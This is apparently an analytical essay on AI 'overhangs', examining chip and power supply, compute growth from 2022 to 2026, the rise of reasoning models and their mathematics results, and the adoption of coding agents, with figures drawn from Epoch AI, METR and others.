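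Other resources had almost no spare capacity. The same four designers used over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. Memory makers can convert ordinary production lines to high-bandwidth memory, but it needs three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so converting a line reduces the total memory supply.

Processor manufacturing also had less spare capacity than the 12 per cent figure suggests, because the newest AI chips all need the same few production lines. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which make the latest designs from Nvidia and Google, ran at about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025 and at close to 100 per cent by the end of the year.

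### Why nobody built more fabs in 2023

CNAS found that TSMC and the major memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than they had in 2022. This was a second recognition lag, among suppliers that the boom depended on but that didn't yet trust it. If chip manufacturers had started building new fabs as soon as ChatGPT became popular, some of those fabs would be open by now.

They had reasons to be cautious. During the pandemic, customers afraid of shortages had ordered the same chips twice, and manufacturers who expanded to meet those orders lost a lot of money. The memory business had over 20 significant producers in the 1990s and has three main ones today, largely because companies built too much during booms. When asked in January 2026 whether demand for AI was real, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, answered, "I'm also very nervous about it."

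The cost of a fab can't have been the main obstacle for the industry as a whole. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* compares what Nvidia earns with what TSMC spends. TSMC invested about $150 billion over five years, and Nvidia uses roughly a fifth of its capacity. Spread over five years, Nvidia's share is

$150 billion × 0.2 ÷ 5 = $6 billion a year

From that, Nvidia was on course for about $200 billion of revenue in 2025. Its profit for that year would have covered everything TSMC invested in the previous three. The essay calls this a "fab capex overhang" because buyers of AI chips already pay enough to finance entire new generations of fabs.

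The $6 billion leaves out TSMC's running costs, memory, and Nvidia's design work, so the comparison exaggerates the profit in making chips. One reader also objected that the comparison doesn't show whether the existing fabs are enough. But it is good evidence that a lack of confidence and time, rather than money, kept fabs scarce.

The same may be true of power equipment. The three largest makers of gas turbines expect to earn about $100 billion over five years from around 100 gigawatts of turbines, and together they invest only about $5 billion a year. If data-centre owners paid double, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that investment. The owners could probably afford it, because generating equipment makes up only about 7 per cent of a data centre's cost. Still, a fab or turbine factory financed today won't produce anything for years. Measured in dollars, this ability to finance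 new factories was the largest source of slack in the build-out, but it was also the slowest to use.

### Spending and capacity, year by year

The most convenient unit for the world's AI compute is the H100-equivalent, the peak speed of one H100, the Nvidia chip that was standard in 2023 and 2024. The capital expenditure figures below cover Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. They are rounded from the companies' accounts, except for 2026, which is CNAS's figure for the companies' plans. Nvidia's revenue for each year is for the financial year ending the following January. The compute figures are the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates and an allowance for chips Nvidia sold before 2022.

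| Year | Capital expenditure of five cloud companies | Nvidia's data-centre revenue | AI compute sold (H100-equivalents) | Total by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $160 billion | $15 billion | 0.3 million | 0.7 million |
| 2023 | about $150 billion | $48 billion | 1.3 million | 2 million |
| 2024 | about $240 billion | $115 billion | 5.3 million | 7 million |
| 2025 | about $410 billion | $194 billion | 13 million | 20 million |
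| 2026 | almost $700 billion (planned) | $108 billion in one quarter | | about 43 million (September) |

(Chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei enter the count only in 2024, which makes that year's growth look somewhat faster than it was.)

Total capital expenditure did not rise in 2023, although Nvidia's data-centre revenue tripled that year. Much of the early AI spending seems to have come from existing budgets. Amazon, for instance, was cutting back on warehouses after the pandemic. Redirecting a budget is faster than enlarging one, which may be why orders could rise so soon after ChatGPT. From 2024, budgets grew by roughly 70 per cent a year.

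The last row draws on two reports from November 2026. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93 per cent of it from data centres. Its data-centre revenue for the quarter nearly matched that for the whole of 2024. The compute figure is based on Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which reported that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips when they are ready for installation, so its totals include chips that were not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation. A delay of three to six months between sale and use would explain the gap, because when sales grow this fast, even a short delay leaves a large share of all the chips ever made not yet in use.

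### Whether compute grew 1,000-fold

Newman writes that the world's AI computing capacity has increased by a factor of 1,000 since the beginning of 2022, and also that it doubles every seven months. Both can't be right. There are 52 months between January 2022 and Newman's essay of May 2026, enough for 7.4 doublings, and

2^7.4 ≈ 170

The thousandfold figure probably comes from a chart of Epoch AI's running total of chips sold. The chart leaves out chips sold before 2022, so the total starts at zero, and almost any multiple is possible with an early enough starting date. The total grew 430-fold from the end of March 2022, when it was about 47,000 H100-equivalents, to late 2025, when it was 20 million. A thousandfold increase would require starting from 20,000, which the total passed within its first four weeks.

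A separate series from Epoch AI covers the missing chips. It puts the combined capacity of all Nvidia chips in use at the start of 2022 at about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, equivalent to 420,000 H100s at about 10¹⁵ each. With those older chips included, the total grew about 50-fold by the end of 2025 and about 70-fold by May 2026.

That estimate could be too low. The older series shows roughly twice as much new Nvidia compute in 2022 as the newer one. If it overstates the starting stock by the same factor, the increase by May 2026 was closer to 140-fold. Counting Google's early chips, which neither series includes, would lower the figure again. A thousandfold increase is far too high under any of these assumptions.

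Epoch AI's doubling time of seven months is for the compute sold each quarter from 2022 to 2025, not the total in existence. The total grew more slowly because it started with several years' worth of older chips. The seven-month figure is also out of date, because Epoch AI now finds that new capacity has doubled only every nine months since 2024.

### Whether larger clusters slow the growth

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that the growth of compute would soon slow because bigger projects take longer. A company that needs less than $30 million of compute can rent it almost at once. If it needs up to $1 billion, it can buy chips and wait half a year. At around $3 billion it needs a new data centre, at $10 billion or more perhaps a power plant, and at $300 billion the world needs new chip factories. Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a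 model and releasing it, but it said the figure could be as low as four months.

The argument also depends on how investors behave. Because nobody knows what the returns will be, investors prefer to increase spending in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, checking the results before continuing. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. If each stage takes longer than the last, the evidence for funding the next one also arrives later. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with the longer lead times, Epoch AI expected one around 2035.

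A constant delay wouldn't slow growth, since everything would simply arrive later by the same amount. Only a lengthening delay does so, and some arithmetic suggests how much. Growth of 2.2-fold a year is 0.34 orders of magnitude. If every order of magnitude adds a year, then orders placed over one year arrive over 1.34 years, and capacity grows by

0.34 ÷ 1.34 ≈ 0.26 orders of magnitude a year

or about 1.8-fold. At that rate OpenAI's trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2032. Most of the remaining delay in Epoch AI's forecast therefore seems to come from investors waiting for results.

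In 2026, AI companies mostly turned money into computing capacity without delay. *Data Insights* reported in November that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Growth in the largest data centres did not noticeably slow either. Since August 2024, the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, and the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

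The predicted slowdown is easier to see in the world total. Quarterly sales of compute grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect buyers moving between two generations of Nvidia chips.

The leading developers' computing capacity could grow faster than the total supply of AI compute because they were using only a small share of it. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. They can expand with almost no lead time by renting capacity that others have already built. In 2026 Anthropic took over all of the original Colossus, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, from a competitor that had less use for it.

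This slack is limited. If the two companies start from 20 per cent of the world total and grow a third faster than it does, they will reach 40 per cent in two and a half years and about 80 per cent in five. After that they can grow only as fast as fabs, power stations and funding allow. Epoch AI may therefore have been right about the mechanism but several years early about its effect on the leading developers. The clusters that opened in 2026 also came mostly from decisions made in 2024, when the sums were smaller, so the hardest test will come with the clusters that later, larger sums pay for.

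### A step in sales and a climb in capacity

Compute was already growing fast before ChatGPT. From early 2019 to late 2022, the total speed of Nvidia's AI chips rose about 2.5-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found the same rate for the leading AI supercomputers between 2019 and 2025. About half of that growth came from more chips and half from better ones.

Nvidia's sales jumped in 2023. They were nearly flat over the last three quarters of 2022, at 71,000 to 77,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, but reached 450,000 in the last quarter of 2023. The older trend of 2.5-fold growth a year would have brought them to about 190,000. Actual sales were 2.3 times that, which put them eleven months ahead of the trend. (Starting the trend two quarters earlier reduces this to six months.) By the third quarter of 2025 sales were twelve months ahead, so nearly all of the gain came in the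 first year. A jump of ten years would have required sales more than 9,000 times the trend.

The stock of compute rose much more smoothly, because each quarter's chips added to all the earlier ones. Several years' worth of capacity never arrived at once. The stock grew about threefold a year from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025, somewhat faster than before ChatGPT, and 2.6-fold in the year to autumn 2026. That latest figure is almost back to the pre-ChatGPT rate, as one would expect after a one-time jump in sales.

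## Reasoning models and mathematics, 2021 to 2026

While technology companies waited for chips and power, some of the fastest progress of 2024 and 2025 came from a method that at first needed very little training compute. In this method, developers trained language models to reason before answering, using problems whose answers a program could check. OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with a paper explaining how to train such a model.

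### What ordinary language models left unused

A language model does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes, however hard the question. For a model with N parameters,

compute per answer ≈ 2 × N × tokens written

A model that works through a problem in 10,000 tokens uses a hundred times as much compute as one that answers in 100. The compute a model uses to answer is usually called test-time compute. A user can also increase it by having the model attempt a problem many times and picking one of the attempts.

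Extra time helps little if the model strays from the problem or builds on an early mistake. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, teaches it to use the time better. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices that led to correct answers. Nobody has to write out examples of good reasoning. Before 2024, developers used nearly all their training compute for pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text.

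### The precursors in print

Game-playing programs had long relied on test-time compute. In 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 when it searched possible continuations before each move, but only 3,055 when it played its network's top-ranked move without searching.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how training compute trades off against test-time compute. Andy Jones, who had written about an AI overhang in 2020, trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board, and varied how far they searched before moving. Ten times the training compute could replace about 15 times the test-time compute. Jared Kaplan, who had led OpenAI's scaling study, suggested the experiment, which was an afterthought in a paper about board sizes.

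Suppose the same exchange rate held for a language model that cost $40 million to train and 1 cent per answer. Matching a training run 100 times larger would take 15² = 225 times the test-time compute, or $2.25 per answer. The larger run would cost about $4 billion more, so longer thinking would be cheaper for anyone with fewer than about 1.8 billion questions. Nobody knew whether language models would behave like Hex programs, and even in Hex the gains from searching further eventually levelled off.

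In 2020, players of AI Dungeon, a text game built on GPT-3, noticed that the model did better at arithmetic when a character explained each step. In October 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model to judge another's solutions to school math word problems. When the judging model picked the best of 100 attempts by a model with 6 billion parameters, the smaller model slightly outperformed one with 175 billion that answered once.

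In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published a paper on chain-of-thought prompting, which means showing the model a few worked solutions before asking a question. The method raised PaLM's score on the same kind of word problems from 18 to 57 per cent. Two months later Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced a "self-taught reasoner", a model that wrote out its reasoning and was retrained on the attempts that reached the right answer. This is close to how o1 and R1 were later trained, but the model had only 6 billion parameters and solved just 11 per cent of the word problems after this training.

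In May 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used 800,000 human judgements of individual reasoning steps to train a model that scores each step of a solution. Choosing the solution this model rated highest out of 1,860 attempts per problem solved 78 per cent of a set of competition problems, compared with 70 per cent for choosing the most common answer.

### What o1 and R1 could do

The AIME is a 15-question exam for the best American high-school mathematicians. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the 2024 questions on average, and o1 solved 74 per cent. Taking a vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83 per cent, and using a scoring model to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 per cent. The improvement over GPT-4o came from a new training method, not from much more training compute, as Epoch AI's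 *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* emphasises. It was also uneven, since OpenAI's testers didn't prefer the early version of o1 to GPT-4o for some writing tasks.

OpenAI published charts that show accuracy rising in a straight line with thinking time. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy takes several times as much thinking time as the last. This is a limit for everyday questions, but it matters less when one correct answer is worth a great deal. The scaling laws for training have the same shape.

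DeepSeek started from V3, its ordinary language model, and applied reinforcement learning with automatic checks on the final answers. An experimental version trained without human examples of reasoning improved its AIME score from 16 to 71 per cent. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* estimates that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, while leading companies often spent tens of millions on pre-training. DeepSeek later gave a figure of $294,000.

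### Failure to notice, or waiting for better models

R1 came almost three years after the self-taught reasoner. Part of that delay was unavoidable, because the method works by reinforcing correct answers and so needs a model that sometimes produces them by itself. Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on a smaller, 32-billion-parameter model, which reached 47 per cent on the AIME.

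August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, is a better candidate for the feasibility date than April 2022, when Google published PaLM. PaLM used nearly as much pre-training compute as V3, but it was trained on too little text for its size and was much weaker. The first public version of GPT-4 scores 126.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, scores 128.8. Ten times the compute used for R1's reinforcement learning would still have been less than a third of GPT-4's training compute. OpenAI therefore probably had an adequate starting model two years before it announced o1.

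Based on the dates below, OpenAI took little more than a year, not two, to recognize the idea's potential, and the rest of the delay was research. Lightman's study used GPT-4, and he later joined the o1 team. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* mentions reports that OpenAI had worked on reasoning models since 2023. Sequoia Capital's podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes combining language models with AlphaGo-style learning as a long-standing "holy grail" for many laboratories.

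Much of that research probably went into finding out which precursor to follow. DeepSeek reported that it had tried both step-by-step scoring and AlphaGo-style search, and that neither worked well enough at scale. Checking only the final answer, the crudest option, worked. A laboratory reading the published papers in 2023 could easily have spent a year on the wrong approach, even though in hindsight the papers lead neatly to R1.

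Researchers in automated theorem proving, a neighbouring field, were less surprised. On the day of the announcement, one of them, Jason Rute, wrote in *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (Zulip chat archive, 2024) that the approach was "very reminiscent" of what already worked in that field. A program can check every line of a formal proof, so training could reliably reward correct proofs.

By late February 2025, less than six months after o1's announcement, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic all had reasoning models. By comparison, an outside company took 15 months to match GPT-3's compute. The other laboratories evidently already had enough chips and suitable starting models. Some had probably begun their own projects before seeing o1, and the rest needed to know that the method would work.

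### How quickly developers used the slack

OpenAI said it trained o3, released in April 2025, with ten times the compute it used for o1. Epoch AI interprets the tenfold figure as covering only reinforcement learning, and notes that the two models were released four months apart. By comparison, total training compute was growing about fourfold a year.

That pace could last only while reinforcement learning was a small part of the total. Epoch AI estimates that R1's took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and the largest training runs of the time exceeded 10²⁶. The gap is a factor of about 170, or 2.2 orders of magnitude. Reinforcement learning was gaining three orders of magnitude a year at o3's pace, and the largest runs 0.6, so it would have caught up in

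2.2 ÷ (3 − 0.6) ≈ 0.9 years

After that, compute for reasoning could grow only as fast as compute in general. At least one developer did use up the room for faster growth about that quickly. In July 2025, xAI said that Grok 4 had used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning did well on tests although its reinforcement learning used less than 0.01 per cent as much compute as its pre-training, but it had first learned from worked solutions written by one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Epoch AI warned that compute might not be the main limit on reinforcement learning, because the method needs a large supply of hard problems with checkable answers, and developers may have to run many side experiments to find out what works.

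### The market fall of January 2025

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent. The company lost about $589 billion in value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for V3 cost about $5.6 million. Investors concluded that if a small Chinese company could match OpenAI for that amount, the world would need far fewer chips.

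The figure had been public for a month in DeepSeek's paper on V3. As with ChatGPT, investors reacted to a popular free product, the DeepSeek app, which had just reached the top of Apple's US download chart. The figure left out salaries, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips.

More importantly, investors wrongly assumed that reasoning models would stay cheap to develop because the early training had cost little. In an essay that month, quoted by Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning. He wrote that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million brought "huge gains", and that companies were already working to raise it to hundreds of millions and billions. Reasoning models also use far more compute for each answer, so their success increased the demand for chips.

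The five large cloud companies raised their capital expenditure by about 70 per cent in 2025 despite the more efficient method, and Nvidia's shares were at a new record by the end of June. It was reasonable to think the method might reduce spending, because it would have if customers had wanted a fixed amount of AI.

### Whether progress sped up

Reasoning models brought a one-off rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, followed by a steeper trend. The rise equals fifteen months of progress if one compares o1 with its best older rival. It is smaller when measured with trend lines fitted to each kind of model, which depend less on any single release. In mid-September 2024, Epoch AI's line for record-setting reasoning models was at 137.3 and its line for non-reasoning models was at 132.6, a difference of about nine months of progress at the old rate. GPT-4.5, the last non-reasoning model to set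 a record for its kind and OpenAI's largest model up to then, scored 137.6 in February 2025. R1, a reasoning model, had scored 139.7 five weeks earlier.

Several analyses date the change to before o1, which seems to rule out reasoning models as the cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates a similar change in another measure to February or March.

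A possible explanation is that these analyses fitted a line that could bend but not jump. If scores rose in one step and then climbed faster, such a line has to bend before the step to meet the later points. The two lines in Epoch AI's data, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, seven months before o1. This can't be the full explanation, because several models without built-in reasoning also lie on the faster trend.

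The other measure is the time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of software, machine-learning and security tasks, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the curve gives it a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes, o3 at 2 hours and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 5 hours 20 minutes.

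| Models released since | Doubling time of the horizon | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The last row probably exaggerates the lasting trend, since a one-off rise in the middle of a two-year period makes growth over the whole period look steeper. The longest horizons are also uncertain. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that allowing for errors in the human times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent.

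It is less clear how far the acceleration extends beyond these tests. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that both measures might share an error, because people choose benchmarks based on what current models can do. Of the four measures Epoch AI examined, the three that showed acceleration concentrate on mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's measure with data on actual research work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the forecast task lengths were 33 and 41 times too long.

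*METR time horizons now 10x/year* expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers had used up the unused potential of reinforcement learning. The record on Epoch AI's index was still following its steeper trend line in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 points. No model in the data beat that score before September, by which time the trend line had risen to 165. Earlier records had stood for just as long, so this isn't yet evidence of a slowdown.

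Anthropic shows signs of a second acceleration, which METR found on the company's own version of the index, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the change. But outsiders can't judge the reasoning properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

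Epoch AI's public scores suggest that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with OpenAI. The score of Anthropic's best model rose by 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and by 22 points a year from then until June 2026. But Anthropic began the second period three points behind OpenAI and ended it in the lead, while the highest score by any model kept rising at its previous rate.

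### The Olympiad forecasts

Mathematics is a good test of how foreseeable this was, because forecasters had given probabilities for AI's progress in it before the method existed. In late 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, debated whether AI would advance smoothly or in jumps. As part of the debate, they estimated the chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The Olympiad is a yearly contest for school pupils, with six problems worth seven points each. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 per cent or more. Christiano said 4 per cent, then raised his estimate to 8 per cent after working through ten years of past contest papers.

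Both men suspected that AI had unused potential in mathematics. Christiano noted that theorem proving had received so little investment that its compute could grow by several orders of magnitude, and that there were probably many easy improvements. He took this mainly as a reason to distrust any trend line, and doubted that the unused potential would be enough. Yudkowsky thought the key trick might already be in one of a thousand papers he hadn't read. Metaculus forecasters, whose version of the question also required the winning program to be open source, gave a median date of 2039.

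In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its experimental reasoning model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points, the minimum for gold. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. Neither solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest. Christiano had separately given a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any year up to 2025.

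The outcome favours Yudkowsky's estimate over Christiano's by two to one, but this is weak evidence from a single event. Both thought gold was unlikely. Christiano was right that theorem proving had slack, but the 2025 winners didn't depend on it. They were general language models, so mathematics benefited from money that companies were spending for other reasons.

### From the Olympiad to open problems

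| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | An OpenAI theorem prover solves two problems adapted from Olympiads |
| July 2024 | Two DeepMind systems score 28 points at the Olympiad, one short of gold, taking up to three days on a problem |
| September 2024 | o1 solves 74 per cent of the AIME |
| July 2025 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach the gold standard |
| January 2026 | AI systems solve a minor problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős |
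| May 2026 | An OpenAI model disproves Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI solves the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem |
| October 2026 | OpenAI proves the Unique Games Conjecture |
| November 2026 | Mathematicians and AI prove the Riemann hypothesis |

The unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified its disproof, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). OpenAI also showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) describes a dispute over credit with the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. The Unique Games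 Conjecture concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, described its proof in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

The Navier–Stokes result also shows how much room there was for test-time compute to grow. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is about 100 years of agent time, or about 100 million times as long as a single 30-second answer. *o1* (2024), a page on the website LifeArchitect, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying on the day o1 was announced that it thought for seconds but that future versions might think for weeks. Brown also asked what people would pay for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof came 26 months later.

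The intermediate steps were therefore visible, and no single step went straight from school mathematics to a famous open problem. But less than 14 months separated Olympiad gold from Navier–Stokes, and there is no agreed scale for measuring how many years of earlier progress that represents.

Progress also looked more sudden to the public than to people inside the labs. Days before the gold-medal announcements in July 2025, independent testers at MathArena gave the same Olympiad problems to publicly available models. The best scored 13 points, well below the 19 needed for bronze. People inside OpenAI and Google had watched their unreleased models improve for months, while the public saw the best known score rise from 13 to 35 within a week.

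## Coding agents and the compute shortage, 2025 to 2026

The training that taught models to solve mathematics problems also suited programming, because a computer can run a program and check whether it works. In the winter of 2025–26, some well-known programmers stopped writing code by hand and began directing coding agents instead. Within a few months, agents were using so much computing power that the companies developing them ran short of chips.

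### What an agent adds to a model

A language model only produces text. A coding agent combines the model with an ordinary program, called a scaffold or harness, that carries out the model's written instructions on a computer. The best-known agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both came out in the first half of 2025.

The scaffold sends the model a description of the task and a list of tools. The model replies with a call to one of the tools, for instance to search the project for a certain function. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model's next calls may edit a file and run the project's tests, and any error messages are added to the input in the same way. This loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or its token budget runs out.

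Long tasks also need a form of memory. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, could take in 200,000 tokens at a time, according to *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025). A scaffold makes room within that limit by condensing older material and keeping plans and notes in files.

Tests are valuable because they let an agent detect faulty code and try again. Suppose a model writes a correct function 60 per cent of the time. A programmer who copies its code from a chat window gets a faulty function 40 per cent of the time. If the scaffold runs tests that catch every fault, and the model gets three independent attempts, it succeeds 94 per cent of the time. Real agents gain less, because tests miss some faults and models repeat their mistakes.

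Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared 18 models in different scaffolds, using public results on tasks such as programming and web research. In the most extreme cases, a scaffold built for the task matched the accuracy of a general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the cost. Prices for a fixed level of performance fall about tenfold a year, so this saving equals about two years of progress. The effect varied, and on one test the specialised scaffold made some models perform worse.

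### Karpathy's two statements

In a podcast published in October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, called the output of agents "slop" and said he mostly used AI to complete lines he was already typing. But in late December he wrote that he could be ten times more powerful if he properly combined what had become available over the past year, and that failing to do so felt like a "skill issue". His December account describes a recognition lag, because the tools existed and programmers hadn't learned to use them.

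*Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quoted both remarks within hours of the December one. Its question comes from Andy Jones's 2020 essay, and it suggests that even people at the cutting edge were trying to catch up with tenfold gains that depended only on the user's skill.

Two months later, Karpathy gave a different account. He wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced on 26 February. He attributed this to the models' quality and persistence. If he is right, agents had little unused potential for most of 2025, and programmers who ignored them had judged them correctly.

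Simon Willison, who co-created the web framework Django, gave a third description in early January. He thought the models had become "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", so that they could suddenly solve many harder problems.

A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand. With an agent, the programmer spends 10 minutes describing the job and 20 reviewing the result, and if the agent fails, still has to do the job by hand. The job has 50 steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time completes 36 per cent of such jobs, so using it takes 68 minutes on average, which is slower than working by hand. At 99 per cent per step, it completes 61 per cent and the average falls to 54 minutes, so the agent saves time.

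Programmers who had given up on agents needed a reason to try again. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, replied to Karpathy that new graduates sometimes used it best because they had no memories of what older models couldn't do. Fowler (2026) adds in *November Inflection* that the Christmas break gave busy people a couple of weeks to experiment. Even Willison was slow to notice the improvement. He had used Opus 4.5 before its release, and when his access ran out he went back to an older model and kept working at the same pace.

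### Whether the models or the users had changed

Capability measurements show no sudden step in late 2025. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released that November, and called it an on-trend improvement, though the uncertainty range was 75 to 350 minutes. One reader of the LessWrong post tested METR's data for breaks in the trend and found a significant one in mid-2024, when the doubling time fell from about eight months to five, but none afterwards. These results count against a sudden leap in the models themselves, but they are compatible with Willison's account, since a steady trend can cross a threshold, and they are little evidence of how well programmers were using the models.

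Better scaffolds are another possible cause. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the real-world gain came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's chart missed it because METR used its own scaffold. METR had tested both products, however, in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), keeping the model fixed and changing only the scaffold. One of METR's own scaffolds, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again.

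To allow for chance, the researcher recalculated the time horizons on many random samples of the results. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's more elaborate scaffold in 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

These results don't contradict those of Gundlach and colleagues, who also counted cost and used different tasks. But they suggest that most of the gain in what an agent can complete comes from having a decent loop at all, and researchers had published one such loop, ReAct, in 2022. Enthusiasts tried the idea with GPT-4 as early as spring 2023, in a program called Auto-GPT, which often got stuck repeating the same steps. People already knew about the method and were trying it, but it needed better models.

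METR's test could have missed some gains because its agents worked alone, whereas a programmer can interrupt, correct the plan or ask for a second look. One reader of the LessWrong post reported that just telling Claude Code to review its own work improved the result considerably. The same reader thought organisations were a larger obstacle, since their routines predate agents and take a long time to redesign.

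Between February and June 2025, METR ran a controlled study in which experienced open-source developers listed their tasks and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers believed it had sped them up. A second study began in August, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports the second study's results.

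| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The change is in the expected direction, but both later confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the second study unreliable because the people who gained most from AI tended to stay out of it. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

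If skill made a tenfold difference, some developers in the study should have gained far more than the rest. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a 25 per cent speed-up for the developer who gained most, against an average of 6 per cent. This is only weak evidence against large unrealised gains, because the keenest users may have been among those who did not take part.

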